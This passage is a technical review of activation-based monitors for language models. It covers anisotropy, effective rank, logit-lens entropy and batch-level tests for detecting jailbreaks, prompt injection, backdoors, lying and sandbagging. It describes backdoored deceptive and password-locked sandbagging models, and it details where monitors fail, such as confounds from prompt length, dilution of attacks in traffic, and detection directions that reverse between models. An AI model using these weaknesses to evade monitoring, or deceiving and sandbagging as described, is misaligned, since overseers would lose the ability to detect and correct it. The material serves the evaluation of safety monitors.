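Centering, which means subtracting the mean, removes any vector added to every token, so the shifted tokens give the same values after centering as the originals. An attack that shifted every token by the same vector would therefore raise uncentered anisotropy but leave centered anisotropy unchanged.

Centering does not solve the problem of a massive activation at the first token. In the last column of the table, the mean would shift toward the long token. After subtracting the mean, the three ordinary tokens would all point away from the long token, with a pairwise cosine similarity of 0.998, and the participation ratio would still be about 1.

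Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that this collapse has to happen. Let *M* be the first token's squared length, *R* the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths, and α a number from 0 to 1 for how closely the others align with the first. Then

σ₁² ≥ *M* + α*R*

If the first token's activation vector has length 100 and those of 199 other tokens have length 1, the strongest direction has at least 98% of the total squared length, even with α = 0. With 1,999 other tokens, that minimum falls to 83%, so prompt length alone can change the reading.

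To check the cause, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the feed-forward step's contribution to the first token in the first layer of Llama 3 8B. Normalized entropy, a measure of spread based on squared singular values, then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. An uncentered rank in the middle layers may therefore mostly reflect the first token, which contains little information about the request. Leaving that token out easily fixes this, as it does for average norms.

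Cosine similarity does not depend on vector length, but a few coordinates can still dominate it. *All Bark and No Bite* calls these coordinates "rogue dimensions". If every token has a large value in the same coordinate, any two tokens will look similar whatever they mean.

The number of tokens matters as well. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive an approximation for the centered participation ratio of a matrix with *P* rows and *Q* columns:

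1/PR(measured) ≈ 1/*P* + 1/*Q* + 1/PR(true)

With 4,096 coordinates and a true value of 50, the measured value is about 14 for 20 tokens and 40 for 200. The approximation assumes independent rows of similar length, so it is only a rough guide for the tokens of one prompt. Chun and colleagues provide a corrected estimator that removes most of the bias by leaving out terms that multiply a row or column by itself.

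### Anisotropy as a warning sign

Anisotropy gives a monitor a reference direction. If normal activations all lie in a narrow cone, the monitor can measure the angle between a new activation and the center of the cone, even for a single token.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, use such angles to decide when a model should say "I don't know". They expect activations for familiar questions to stay near the usual direction and those for out-of-distribution questions to leave it. But their "out-of-distribution" questions come from the same datasets as the familiar ones, and are the ones the model answered wrongly. The experiment therefore needs answers labelled as right or wrong, and it tests whether the angles detect errors, not whether they detect a new source of input.

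At each layer, the method measures the angle between the token's activation and the average direction for correct answers, and does the same for incorrect answers. It also measures how much each feed-forward step contributes to the activation and how far the activation rotates. A 32-layer model yields 252 features per token. The method reduces these to two Mahalanobis distances, one from correct answers and one from incorrect answers, and a trained classifier combines them with the model's own confidence.

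On Gemma-3-4B, the full system's AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was between 0.71 and 0.86 on six datasets, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for the model's confidence alone. Adding a trained classifier to the competing scores usually didn't improve them, so the geometric features do seem to add information. Scrambling any one of the four feature groups reduced performance by a similar amount, so the angles contribute, but Xu and colleagues do not report how well the angles work alone. The system's guarantee on the share of answered questions that are correct assumes that new questions resemble the calibration questions, and an attacker's questions may not.

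In *Isotropy Cliffs*, Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026) tracked anisotropy from layer to layer. They gave five models multiple-choice questions and collected the last token's activation from every prompt. They measured the spread of these activations with a score from *IsoScore* (2021), which is 1 when the variance is equal in all directions and 0 when it is all in one. For *d* coordinates, the published algorithm simplifies to (PR − 1)/(*d* − 1), where PR is the participation ratio of the centered activations.

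The score rose from about 0.004 in the early layers to about 0.012 in the middle, then dropped sharply from one layer to the next. With 4,096 coordinates, those values correspond to participation ratios of about 17 and 50. At the drop, the activations separated into clusters by answer. On one dataset, the accuracy of answers read directly from the intermediate layer rose from 26–58% to 68–96%, depending on the model. Steeper drops were associated with higher task accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between the change in log score and accuracy. The correlation was 0.03 for changes in intrinsic dimension.

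Coskun and colleagues also removed the ten strongest directions at the layer just after the drop, which reduced accuracy by up to 40%. Doing the same at the three preceding layers had little effect. They interpret this as evidence that the drop itself matters. A simpler explanation is that the strongest directions encode the answer by that layer, since four clusters of answers can separate along just three directions. Removing the answer would then reduce accuracy regardless of isotropy.

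The study does not test an alarm, and its score is not defined for a single request. There appears to be no published test of anisotropy alone as an alarm for jailbreaks or backdoors.

*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests effective rank more directly, on factual errors. The method samples ten answers to each question, takes one middle-layer activation from each, and computes the effective rank of the ten activations. Disagreement among the answers raises the rank. The AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.86 across three models and four datasets, but the best alternative came within 0.003 on average for each model. *Embedding Trust* (2025) similarly treats wide spread among several long answers as a sign that they are not factual.

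When Wang and colleagues used a single answer and computed the effective rank across neighboring layers, the AUROC fell to about 0.57, close to chance. Most of the useful information therefore came from comparing answers, which requires generating each answer ten times.

### Rift and the "naive liar"

Rift uses a single pass through the model and reports far better results on lies. Nyoma computes the residual rank of the token activations at each layer, with *k* = 8, and averages over layers. The first experiment fine-tunes GPT-2 to answer factual questions correctly, except when the word "TRIGGER" precedes the question. A separate "naive liar" model learns only the wrong answers. If wrong answers alone raised the rank, it should rise in both models.

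| Condition | Prompt | Answer | Rank, GPT-2 small | Rank, GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Question | Correct | 0.076 | 0.082 |
| Deceptive | Trigger and question | Wrong | 0.165 | 0.178 |
| Naive liar | Question | Wrong | 0.077 | 0.078 |

The effective rank was 2.1 to 2.3 times higher for the deceptive model than for the naive liar, though both gave the same wrong answers. Nyoma attributes the difference to a conflict between the answer and the information stored in the model.

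The comparison rules out wrong answers as the cause, but only the deceptive prompts contain the trigger. An extra word can matter a great deal when a prompt has only a few more than eight tokens. A 12-token prompt has four singular values outside the top eight, and a three-token trigger would raise that to seven. Adding the trigger to the naive liar's prompts would have been a better control. It is also unclear whether the naive liar lacks the correct facts, because GPT-2 may have learned some of them before fine-tuning.

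In a second experiment, without fine-tuning, Nyoma asked three chat models to play a character in a story where the true answer is wrong. For each model, Nyoma kept only the facts that it answered correctly when asked directly but falsely in the role-play.

| Model | Honest answers | Lies | Pairs in which the lie had the higher rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.160 | 0.227 | 18 of 18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.198 | 0.279 | 40 of 40 |
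| Phi-3-mini | 0.117 | 0.300 | 34 of 34 |

These results are consistent, but the two prompts in each pair differ in more than honesty. One is a short question, and the other includes a story and an instruction to stay in character. A false answer the user requested also misleads nobody, so it is a weak stand-in for deception.

The bluffing game is closer to what a monitor needs to catch. Nyoma tells the model that to win, it must make the user believe something false, and lets it invent the lie. The comparison prompt is nearly the same length but asks the model to help a teammate. The lie had the higher rank on all 24 facts for Qwen2.5-7B and all 11 for Phi-3. Telling the models to make their lies sound natural did not hide them, and the average rank rose, although that instruction also made the prompt longer.

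This is the best evidence in the study, because the model generates its own lie and length can explain little of the gap. But the instructions still differ, and being told to deceive might change the rank whether or not the model lies. The test began with 35 facts, and Phi-3 lied on only 11 that it knew. If the 24 excluded facts include some that it knew and answered truthfully despite the instruction to bluff, the ranks for those answers could help show whether the statistic changes with the lie or with the instruction.

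### From matched pairs to single answers

Nyoma's method takes two answers to the same question, exactly one of which is a lie, and picks the lie. A runtime monitor usually has only one answer and must compare its rank with a fixed threshold. Suppose the residual rank of honest answers varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.05, and lying always adds 0.03. Picking the answer with the higher rank in each pair would then always be right. But if the ranks are normally distributed, the AUROC for unpaired answers would be only 0.66, and a threshold with a 5% false positive rate would catch about 15% of lies.

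Rift did better than this in its own tests. The AUROC was 1.0 for role-play lies on Phi-3 and for both models in the bluffing game, so a single threshold for each set would have separated it perfectly. But each set consists of short factual questions in one format. Real traffic also includes emails, code and fiction, and the study gives no false alarm rate for any of them.

Uncertainty can also raise the rank. In an unpaired comparison on Qwen2.5-1.5B, hallucinated answers averaged 0.208 and honest ones 0.176, while lies averaged 0.227 in the role-play test. A threshold that caught most lies on this model might also flag many hallucinations as lies. The gap between hallucinations and lies was wider on Qwen2.5-7B, where they averaged 0.227 and 0.279, and on Phi-3 every lie scored above every hallucination. Nyoma suggests that the problem shrinks as models become more capable, but three models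 from two families are too few to establish a trend.

Sequence length is a bigger obstacle. If all *n* singular values are equal, residual rank with *k* = 8 is 1 − 8/*n*, so going from 20 to 40 tokens raises it from 0.6 to 0.8. A first token with a massive activation can make the relative change much larger. If the first token's activation has norm 100, and the others have norm 1 and are perpendicular to it and to one another, residual rank rises from 0.10 for 20 tokens to 0.23 for 40. This 2.3-fold increase is as large as the effect in the GPT-2 experiment. The published formula doesn't center the activations or exclude the first token.

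Nyoma tested for this on Qwen2.5-1.5B by adding repeated copies of "Note:" to honest prompts until they were as long as the role-play prompts. The average rank of honest answers rose from 0.160 to 0.179, about a quarter of the way to the lies' average of 0.238. All 20 lies still had a higher rank than their honest counterparts.

But repeated filler is a weak control because it adds tokens without much variety. In the flat example, adding 20 identical tokens to the first 20 would lower the residual rank from 0.60 to 0.53, while adding 20 perpendicular ones would raise it to 0.80. Real activations of repeated tokens aren't identical, but *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in Pythia 410M. More repetition sharply reduced the entropy of a prompt's token activations in the middle layers, whereas longer prompts generally raised it. Padding with ordinary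 sentences might therefore have closed more of the gap.

The filler may not be neutral either. When Nyoma used it in a separate test of trained probes, the AUROC of a probe transferred from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. Phi-3 also had the largest difference in residual rank between lies and honest answers, but Nyoma did not repeat the length-matched rank test on that model. A more convincing control would use a role-play prompt of the same length in which the character must answer correctly.

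## Entropy of intermediate predictions

Effective rank measures how activations spread out, regardless of which tokens they predict. Another method converts each activation into a next-token prediction and measures the prediction's entropy, or uncertainty. A harmful prompt might make entropy unusually high in the model's middle layers, or make it change unusually over the course of the prompt. In the main test, AUROC ranged from 1.00 on some pairs of datasets to 0.09 on another, and prompt length may explain much of both results.

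### From an activation to an entropy

A model normally applies its output matrix *W* only to activations from the final layer. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an activation *h* from an earlier layer, in effect skipping the layers in between:

*p* = softmax(*W* · Norm(*h*))

Norm is the model's final normalization step, and *p* holds one probability for every token in the vocabulary. The entropy of this prediction is

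*H* = −Σ *p*ᵥ log *p*ᵥ

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens. If their probabilities are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.17. If each has a probability of 0.25, the entropy is log 4, or 1.39, which is the maximum for four tokens. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so its maximum is 11.8. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that entropy is usually high in early layers and drops sharply in later ones.

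The normalization step affects the entropy. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens give an entropy of 0.83, but doubling the scores lowers it to 0.44. Without normalization, scaling up an activation therefore lowers the entropy of the prediction. *TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) includes the step when using the lens to detect factual errors. The formula in *What Intermediate Layers Know* omits it. If the code does too, the entropies in that study partly measure activation norms.

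The logit lens also assumes that a middle layer encodes its prediction in the same form as the last layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that this assumption often fails. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the last token the model had read. On GPT-Neo 2.7B, the lens systematically favored some tokens over others until the very end of the network.

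Their tuned lens corrects each activation before decoding it:

TunedLens(*h*) = LogitLens(*Ah* + *b*)

Each layer has its own matrix *A* and offset *b*, trained to make the layer's early prediction match the model's final one as closely as possible. The training uses ordinary text and needs no labelled attacks. Viswanathan and colleagues compared intrinsic dimension with tuned-lens entropy.

Belrose and colleagues also tested both lenses for detecting prompt injection. They gave Pythia 12B questions from nine multiple-choice tasks, with or without an added instruction to ignore everything else and print a particular wrong answer. They recorded the log probability of each possible answer at every layer, and fitted outlier detectors to the records from normal prompts only. With local outlier factor, the tuned lens had an AUROC of 1.00 on five tasks. The logit lens had an AUROC of 1.00 on one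 of those five and between 0.61 and 0.79 on the other four.

However, a variant of Mahalanobis distance at a single middle layer also scored 1.00 on those five tasks, and on a sixth where the tuned lens scored only 0.68. The tuned lens did clearly better on one task (0.81 versus 0.57). Every attack added the same sentence, and no control added a harmless one, so any of these detectors might have responded to the extra text.

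### Other quantities called entropy

The entropy behind effective rank is computed from singular values, and attention entropy measures how evenly an attention head divides its weight among earlier tokens, so neither involves the vocabulary. In *TERM*, attention entropy ranges from 0, when all the weight is on one token, to 1, when every token gets the same weight.

The entropy of decoded predictions, attention entropy and matrix entropy can differ widely for the same token, so a result for one is weak evidence about the others. For example, an attention head may put all its weight on one earlier word while the model's prediction is spread over thousands of possible next words. *Entropy-Lens* (2025) also treats the three as separate quantities.

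### Trends across a prompt

*What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci et al., 2026) tested logit-lens entropy on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 7B. It measured entropy at every prompt position in eight evenly spaced layers of each model, including the first and last. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The main harmless sets were UltraChat, a collection of ordinary assistant requests, and the benign part of WildJailbreak. Pairing each harmful set with each of these harmless sets gave six pairs, each with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. A third harmless set, from JailbreakBench, served as hard negatives.

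They compared simple summaries, such as the mean entropy of a prompt, with statistics that describe a trend. Kendall's τ looks at every pair of positions and asks whether the later one has higher or lower entropy:

τ = (pairs that rise − pairs that fall) / (number of pairs)

In a trace of five tokens with entropies 5.0, 4.2, 4.6, 3.1 and 2.7, one of the ten pairs rises (4.2 to 4.6) and the other nine fall, so τ is (1 − 9)/10, or −0.8. Reversing the order of the values would change τ to +0.8 but leave the mean at 3.92.

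The main text defines monotonicity as the share of single steps that move in the direction typical of harmful prompts. If that direction is down, the trace 3.0, 2.5, 2.0, 1.5, 6.0 scores 3 out of 4, but its τ is only −0.2 because the last value is higher than all the earlier ones.

The table gives AUROC at the layer about 69% of the way through each model. The columns headed "one pair" compare UltraChat with AdvBench, and the others average all six pairs.

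| Model | Mean entropy, one pair | Monotonicity, one pair | Monotonicity, six pairs | Kendall's τ, six pairs | Trend in harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.669 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.798 | Down |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.889 | 0.939 | 0.941 | 0.752 | Down |
| Gemma 7B | 0.617 | 0.741 | 0.759 | 0.796 | Up |

On this evidence, mean entropy is unreliable and its trend is a better signal. But harmful prompts produced a falling trend in Llama and Qwen and a rising one in Gemma. The study estimated the direction for each model from held-out data, which requires examples of harmful and harmless prompts. A monitor that used Llama's direction on Gemma would mostly flag harmless requests. The cause of the reversal is unknown. It might be how Gemma processes prompts or distortion from the logit lens, and repeating the test with a tuned lens could help distinguish the two.

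### Where in the network the trend appears

Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal is concentrated between about 50% and 85% of the way through the network and weakens at the last layer. Their supplementary tables show a less clear pattern. The values below are averages over the six pairs.

| Model and statistic | First layer | About 25% | About 69% | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
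| Llama, monotonicity | 0.577 | 0.936 | 0.941 | 0.865 |
| Llama, mean entropy | 0.595 | 0.768 | 0.663 | 0.912 |
| Qwen3, monotonicity | 0.750 | 0.931 | 0.941 | 0.929 |
| Qwen3, mean entropy | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.861 | 0.919 |
| Gemma, monotonicity | 0.545 | 0.660 | 0.759 | 0.656 |
| Gemma, mean entropy | 0.589 | 0.564 | 0.657 | 0.638 |

Some of these AUROCs are probably too high, because the supplementary tables seem to use whichever direction gives the higher AUROC for each pair. None of the supplementary values is below 0.5, and the AUROC for Gemma's last-layer monotonicity is 0.656 in the supplement but 0.567 in the main text.

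Only in Gemma does monotonicity have a clear peak in the middle layers. In Llama, it already reaches 0.931 at layer 4 of 32, and in Qwen it barely drops at the end. Kendall's τ also weakens at the last layer, by 0.338 in Gemma, 0.080 in Llama and 0.009 in Qwen.

Mean entropy at the last layer does nearly as well as the best trend statistic on Llama and Qwen. It can be computed from the model's output probabilities without a lens, whereas reading each extra layer requires multiplying by the output matrix again for every token. The case for reading middle layers is therefore weaker than it appears from the main comparison, at least for these two models.

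The best depth for detecting factual errors also varies with the questions. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on entropies from every layer and reached AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.94 across three models and four sets of questions. When they used one layer at a time, the best layer was early or in the middle for some sets and near the end for others.

### When harmless prompts score higher

The harmless JailbreakBench prompts, such as "Explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste," touch on sensitive subjects. When Nikolenko and colleagues used them in place of the main harmless sets, average monotonicity AUROC fell to 0.348 on Llama, 0.347 on Qwen and 0.436 on Gemma. For Llama with StrongREJECT, AUROC fell to 0.090.

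An AUROC of 0.090 means that the score separates the two sets of prompts but ranks them in the wrong order. Reversing the alarm would raise the AUROC to 0.910, so the sets overlap very little. This fits the study's conclusion that the score follows the structure of a prompt and not its harmfulness much better than its other explanation, that the harmless prompts resemble harmful ones and so produce similar entropy traces. Such overlap alone would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

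Prompt length is one structural feature that could produce this reversal. The four JailbreakBench prompts printed in the study are 50 to 72 characters long. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt security, lists average lengths for the harmful sets, evidently in characters. The table shows these lengths alongside the AUROCs for monotonicity against the JailbreakBench prompts. The AdvBench figures are derived from the published averages.

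| Harmful set | Average length | Llama | Qwen3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 73 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| HarmBench | 88 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| StrongREJECT | 168 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.39 |

AdvBench prompts are about as long as the harmless ones, and their AUROC is close to chance. The longer the harmful prompts, the further the AUROC falls below 0.5. StrongREJECT also had the lowest monotonicity AUROC of the three harmful sets against UltraChat on every model. This pattern suggests that prompt length may affect the AUROC, but three datasets are too few to establish a cause, and these sets also differ in style.

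The study defines monotonicity in two ways. The main formula counts steps, while a supplementary list measures upward changes relative to total variation, which gives large steps more weight. The code appears to use the weighted version. One printed prompt has a τ of −0.673, which matches a trace of 11 values. Counting the ten steps in such a trace would give a multiple of 0.1, but the prompt's reported monotonicity is 0.297.

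Let *V* be the total size of all the steps, up and down. The weighted share of upward movement is then

½ + (*H*_last − *H*_first)/(2*V*)

In the five-token example, entropy falls by 2.3 overall and *V* is 3.1, so the upward share is 0.13. If a longer prompt had the same first and last entropies but ten times the movement, its share would be 0.46, close to the value for no trend. On Llama and Qwen, a short prompt whose entropy falls would therefore look more harmful than a long one with the same fall. If most UltraChat and WildJailbreak prompts are longer than the harmful requests, the difference in length alone could produce high AUROCs on the main pairs.

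Another supplementary result fits the same explanation. At Llama's first layer, the maximum entropy across the prompt had an average AUROC of 0.930, while mean entropy reached only 0.595. The first layer does little to process a request's meaning, but a longer prompt has more positions where a high value can occur.

Attention entropy is just as sensitive to the choice of harmless prompts. In *TERM*, some layers separated harmful requests from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with AUROCs near 1.0. When the comparison set was general harmless instructions, many layers had AUROCs close to 0.5 and some fell below it. Mahalanobis distance showed a similar reversal on AdvBench.

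Other features of the design limit what the high AUROCs can show about jailbreaks. The three harmful sets consist largely of direct requests, without the role-play or coded text that attackers use to get past safeguards. The listed Qwen3 model is a chat version, but the listed Llama and Gemma models are base versions, which have not been trained to refuse harmful requests and so have few safeguards to bypass. Nikolenko and colleagues did not check whether the prompts produced harmful answers. They chose the 69% depth because it did best on average across the three models.

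They also ran no comparison with prompt length, perplexity (the exponential of average surprisal) or a trained probe, and they list all three as future work. They describe the result as a diagnostic signal, not a finished detector. A classifier given only the token count would be the most informative addition, because it could show whether the entropy trace adds anything beyond token count on the six main pairs.

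### Entropy while the model answers

A monitor can also track the entropy of the model's next-token predictions during generation. Some backdoors and prompt injections make the model produce a fixed text chosen by the attacker. *DualSentinel* (2026) describes an "entropy lull" during that text, in which entropy stays unusually low and steady because the model gives almost all the probability to one token at each step.

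But ordinary writing becomes predictable too. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) found that as models see more of a text, a growing share of next tokens becomes almost certain. A chatbot that copies out a standard license or repeats a passage from the user's document could produce a similar drop in entropy, so an entropy monitor needs calibration on harmless answers that contain a lot of copying.

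Low output entropy seems less useful for detecting jailbroken answers, which have no fixed text. *TERM* compared several signals on three chat models, using 650 jailbreak prompts and 550 harmless prompts chosen to sound sensitive. With thresholds intended to keep false alarms at or below 5%, next-token entropy caught 16.0% of jailbreaks within the first 32 steps of generation, and attention entropy caught 75.1%. Much of this gap was present before the first word of the answer, when next-token entropy had caught 4.9% and attention entropy 36.0%.

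The attention result relied on labelled data to choose whether high or low values should raise the alarm. That choice can matter a lot. *TERM*'s own signal, a running total based on changes in attention entropy, caught almost no jailbreaks when the alarm was fixed on high values, while a version whose direction matched the labelled data caught 77.3%.

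## Statistics computed over batches of requests

An operator can detect that attacks are arriving by averaging a statistic over enough requests, even if the statistic barely separates individual attacks from normal prompts. The alarm applies to a whole batch and usually comes after the model has answered many of the attacks. A harmless change in what users ask can also trigger it.

### Averaging and dilution

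If a statistic has a standard deviation of 1 on normal requests and the requests are independent, its average over *n* requests has a standard error of 1/√*n*. Averaging 10,000 requests therefore makes the random error 100 times smaller.

But normal traffic dilutes the attacks. If a share ρ of the requests are attacks, and each attack raises the statistic by δ standard deviations, the average rises by only ρδ. Measured in standard errors, the rise is

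*z* = ρδ√*n*

An alarm set at four standard errors therefore needs about (4/(ρδ))² requests. The table gives the result for δ = 2.

| Attacks as share of traffic | Rise in the average | Requests needed | Attacks among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 400 | 40 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 40,000 | 400 |
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 4,000,000 | 4,000 |

If attacks become ten times rarer, the operator needs 100 times as many requests, and ten times as many attacks arrive before the alarm. At these batch sizes, the expected average is exactly at the threshold, so the alarm would go off only about half the time. Catching 98% of batches in which 1% of requests are attacks takes about 90,000 requests per batch.

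For rare attacks, counting high scores can work better than averaging. If the scores of 40,000 normal requests follow a standard normal distribution, about 54 of them should exceed 3. With 400 attacks in the batch, the expected count rises to about 117, more than eight standard deviations above 54. But the operator must know accurately how often normal requests score above 3. If the true share is 1% instead of 0.135%, the same attacks raise the count by only about three standard deviations.

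Requests aren't fully independent, because people often ask about the same things at the same time. An average correlation of 0.0001 between pairs of requests makes the variance of a 40,000-request average five times as large, so a rise that would be four standard errors if requests were independent is less than two.

### Persistent homology

An average doesn't capture how the activations in a batch are arranged. Persistent homology describes the arrangement by treating each activation as a point, joining any two points within a certain distance of each other, and gradually increasing that distance. At first, every point is its own cluster. As the distance grows, clusters merge, and joined points sometimes form a loop around a gap, which later fills in. The method records the distances at which each cluster or loop appears and disappears.

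Four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 start as four clusters. At a distance of 1, adjacent corners connect, which merges the clusters into one and creates a loop. At 1.41, opposite corners connect too and the loop fills in, so its lifetime is 0.41.

In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025) applied this method to clouds of last-token activations, with one point per prompt. They tested indirect prompt injection on six models with 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters. They also trained two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, to sandbag (deliberately underperform) on hazardous subjects unless the prompt contained a password.

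At each layer they studied, they drew 64 subsamples of normal activations and 64 of adversarial ones, each containing 4,096 activations. They reduced each subsample to 41 numbers, such as the average lifetime of its clusters, and removed numbers that were closely correlated with others. A logistic regression classifier then identified every held-out subsample correctly, both in the prompt injection tests on all six models and for the sandbagging version of Mistral.

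These results are for subsamples of thousands of prompts, so they don't show that the method can classify a single prompt. Every subsample was also entirely normal or entirely adversarial, which is the easiest case in the dilution table. In Mistral's middle and last layers, subsamples of only 100 activations were enough for perfect classification.

The held-out subsamples weren't independent of the training ones. In the prompt injection test, the 128 subsamples contain about 524,000 activations, but the dataset has only about 62,000 prompts. Each prompt therefore appears in about eight subsamples on average, so the test provides little evidence about prompts from a new source.

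Simpler classifiers did nearly as well at classifying single activations, a task that is harder and more useful for stopping a request. With 1,000 clean and 1,000 injected prompts on Mistral, linear discriminant analysis was 99.5% accurate at layer 1 and 100% accurate at layers 8, 16, 24 and 32. Logistic regression rose from 87% at layer 1 to 99.5% at layer 8 and 100% from layer 16 onward. These classifiers and the one that used persistent homology all learned from labelled attacks.

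Fay and colleagues mainly study how attacks change the shape of the cloud of activations. In all six models, injected prompts made clusters merge later, which means the activations were more spread out. The injected prompts also usually produced fewer loops, which lasted longer. However, the number of loops did not fall in the last layer of the smallest model, and it changed in no consistent direction in the 70-billion-parameter model. Doubling the norm of every activation would double every distance, so a difference in norms could explain the later merging but not the change in the number of loops.

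The sandbagging results are less consistent. In Mistral, loops formed later without the password at layers 1 and 8, but earlier at layers 16, 24 and 32. In Llama, they formed later without the password at all five layers. An operator would therefore need labelled examples to know whether earlier or later formation is suspicious. The password is also a confound, because the classifier may be detecting the extra text in the prompt. An operator who doesn't know the password has only the model's sandbagging activations and nothing to compare them to.

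The study also includes a version that works on one prompt. It plots each coordinate of the activation as a point, using the coordinate's values at two consecutive layers. In Mistral, injected prompts produced simpler shapes than clean ones in early layers and more complex shapes after about layer 12. These are averages over 1,000 prompts of each kind, so they don't show how well the shapes would separate individual requests.

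### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test assesses whether two collections of data came from the same distribution. *Failing Loudly* (2018) reduced the data a machine learning system receives to fewer dimensions, then used such tests to detect changes in it. For a language model, the test compares a batch of recent requests with a reference set of normal ones.

A common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

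MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

The *x*'s are vectors from the recent batch, the *y*'s are vectors from the reference set, and *k* is a similarity score that is high for nearby vectors. If the batch and the reference set have the same distribution, vectors are about as similar across the two as within each, and the result is close to zero.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) used MMD to detect people who query a model many times to train a copy on its answers. The vectors came from a separate text encoder, but the results show the effect of dilution. When attacks made up 5% of a batch, the test flagged 1.2% of batches with 100 queries and 74.4% of batches with 1,500. When they made up 10%, it flagged 4.8% of the smaller batches and 93.6% of the larger ones. On single queries, Mahalanobis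 distance had an AUROC of only 0.70.

*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (2026) applies a two-sample test to a language model's activations. The test compares a batch of requests with a reference set free of attacks, and it requires no labelled attacks. It is adaptive, meaning it searches for the difference between the batch and the reference set instead of relying on a fixed rule, which new attacks could get around. It returns an anomaly score and a set of features that show where in activation space the difference lies.

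On a collection of Llama 3 jailbreaks, the test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. The features also separated the jailbreaks into two groups, direct requests and requests with elaborate scaffolding, which lay in nearly perpendicular directions. The same division appears in harmless prompts, so the features at least partly reflect how a prompt is written. A rise in harmless prompts with elaborate scaffolding might therefore also trigger the alarm.

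Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*, describe each step of an adaptive test called SparKer. It estimates

*f*(*x*) = log(density of the new batch at *x* / density of the reference set at *x*)

This function is zero wherever the two densities match. SparKer builds it from a few bell-shaped bumps, which start wide and narrow as they move toward regions where the densities differ. Because each bump covers a limited region, the test can detect a small group of similar attacks that would barely change the overall average.

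A flexible search will always find some difference, even between two normal batches. SparKer therefore repeats the whole search on 300 batches resampled from the reference set. The *p*-value is the share of those runs that score higher than the new batch. Random differences affect those runs in the same way, so they make attacks harder to detect but don't raise the false alarm rate.

One experiment used batches of 1,000 lines that mixed Dante's *Divine Comedy* with imitations written by Llama 3 70B. At a false positive rate of 5%, SparKer detected nearly all batches in which 5% of the lines were imitations, at least five times as many as any other method tested. The difference was also visible in the highest-scoring lines, many of which began with "Poca sapienza è" ("little wisdom is"), a construction that Dante never uses in the poem. As with MMD, the vectors came from a separate text encoder,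 so the experiment doesn't show how well SparKer would work on a guarded model's activations.

### Using a batch to score single requests

Batch data can also improve the scores of individual requests. In the "Alice" and "Bob" experiments, EleutherAI found that methods using whole batches of test questions performed better than methods scoring each question alone. On Mistral 7B, it reports a mean AUROC of 0.94 for quantum entropy, the best batch method, and 0.87 for Mahalanobis distance, the best method without batch data. Johnston and colleagues report a somewhat lower figure for Mahalanobis distance.

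Both methods were close to perfect on seven of the ten tasks, so nearly all of the improvement came from science questions, sentiment and sentence pairs. The overall averages imply that mean AUROC on those three tasks rose from about 0.58 to 0.79.

The quantum entropy method rescales the activations so that trusted examples vary equally in every direction, then finds directions in which the test questions' activations have high variance. If many questions trigger the same unusual behavior, they increase the variance along one direction, and each question's position along that direction contributes to its score.

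This helps in the earlier example of a backdoor that shifts one of 1,024 directions by five standard deviations, which Mahalanobis distance barely detects. If a share *q* of the batch contains the trigger, the variance in that direction increases by 25*q*(1 − *q*). By a standard result on random matrices, the direction begins to stand out from noise when this increase exceeds √(1,024/*n*), where *n* is the number of requests in the batch. That takes a few dozen requests if half of them contain the trigger, and about 17,000 if 1% do.

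The method works best when the anomalies have something in common, as Bob's answers do. If every attack affects the activations differently, there may be no shared direction to find.

### Changes in ordinary traffic

A batch alarm shows that recent requests differ from the reference set. A wave of attacks could cause that, but so could a new customer whose users write in Portuguese. Activations contain a lot of information about such harmless differences. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found that a trained probe on an early layer separated two harmless collections of text with an AUROC of 0.866, compared with only 0.643 for harmful and harmless prompts.

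If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.866 corresponds to a gap of about 1.6 standard deviations. When 5% of traffic changes from one of these harmless kinds of text to the other, the average score moves by about 0.08 standard deviations, which is enough to trigger a four-sigma alarm after about 2,600 requests. With larger batches, even smaller harmless changes would trigger the alarm.

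A change in difficulty can have a similar effect. In EleutherAI's questions about city populations, the activations for easy and hard questions separated clearly at layer 16, even when the model was following its normal rule. A two-sample test calibrated on the easy questions could raise a false alarm on the hard ones.

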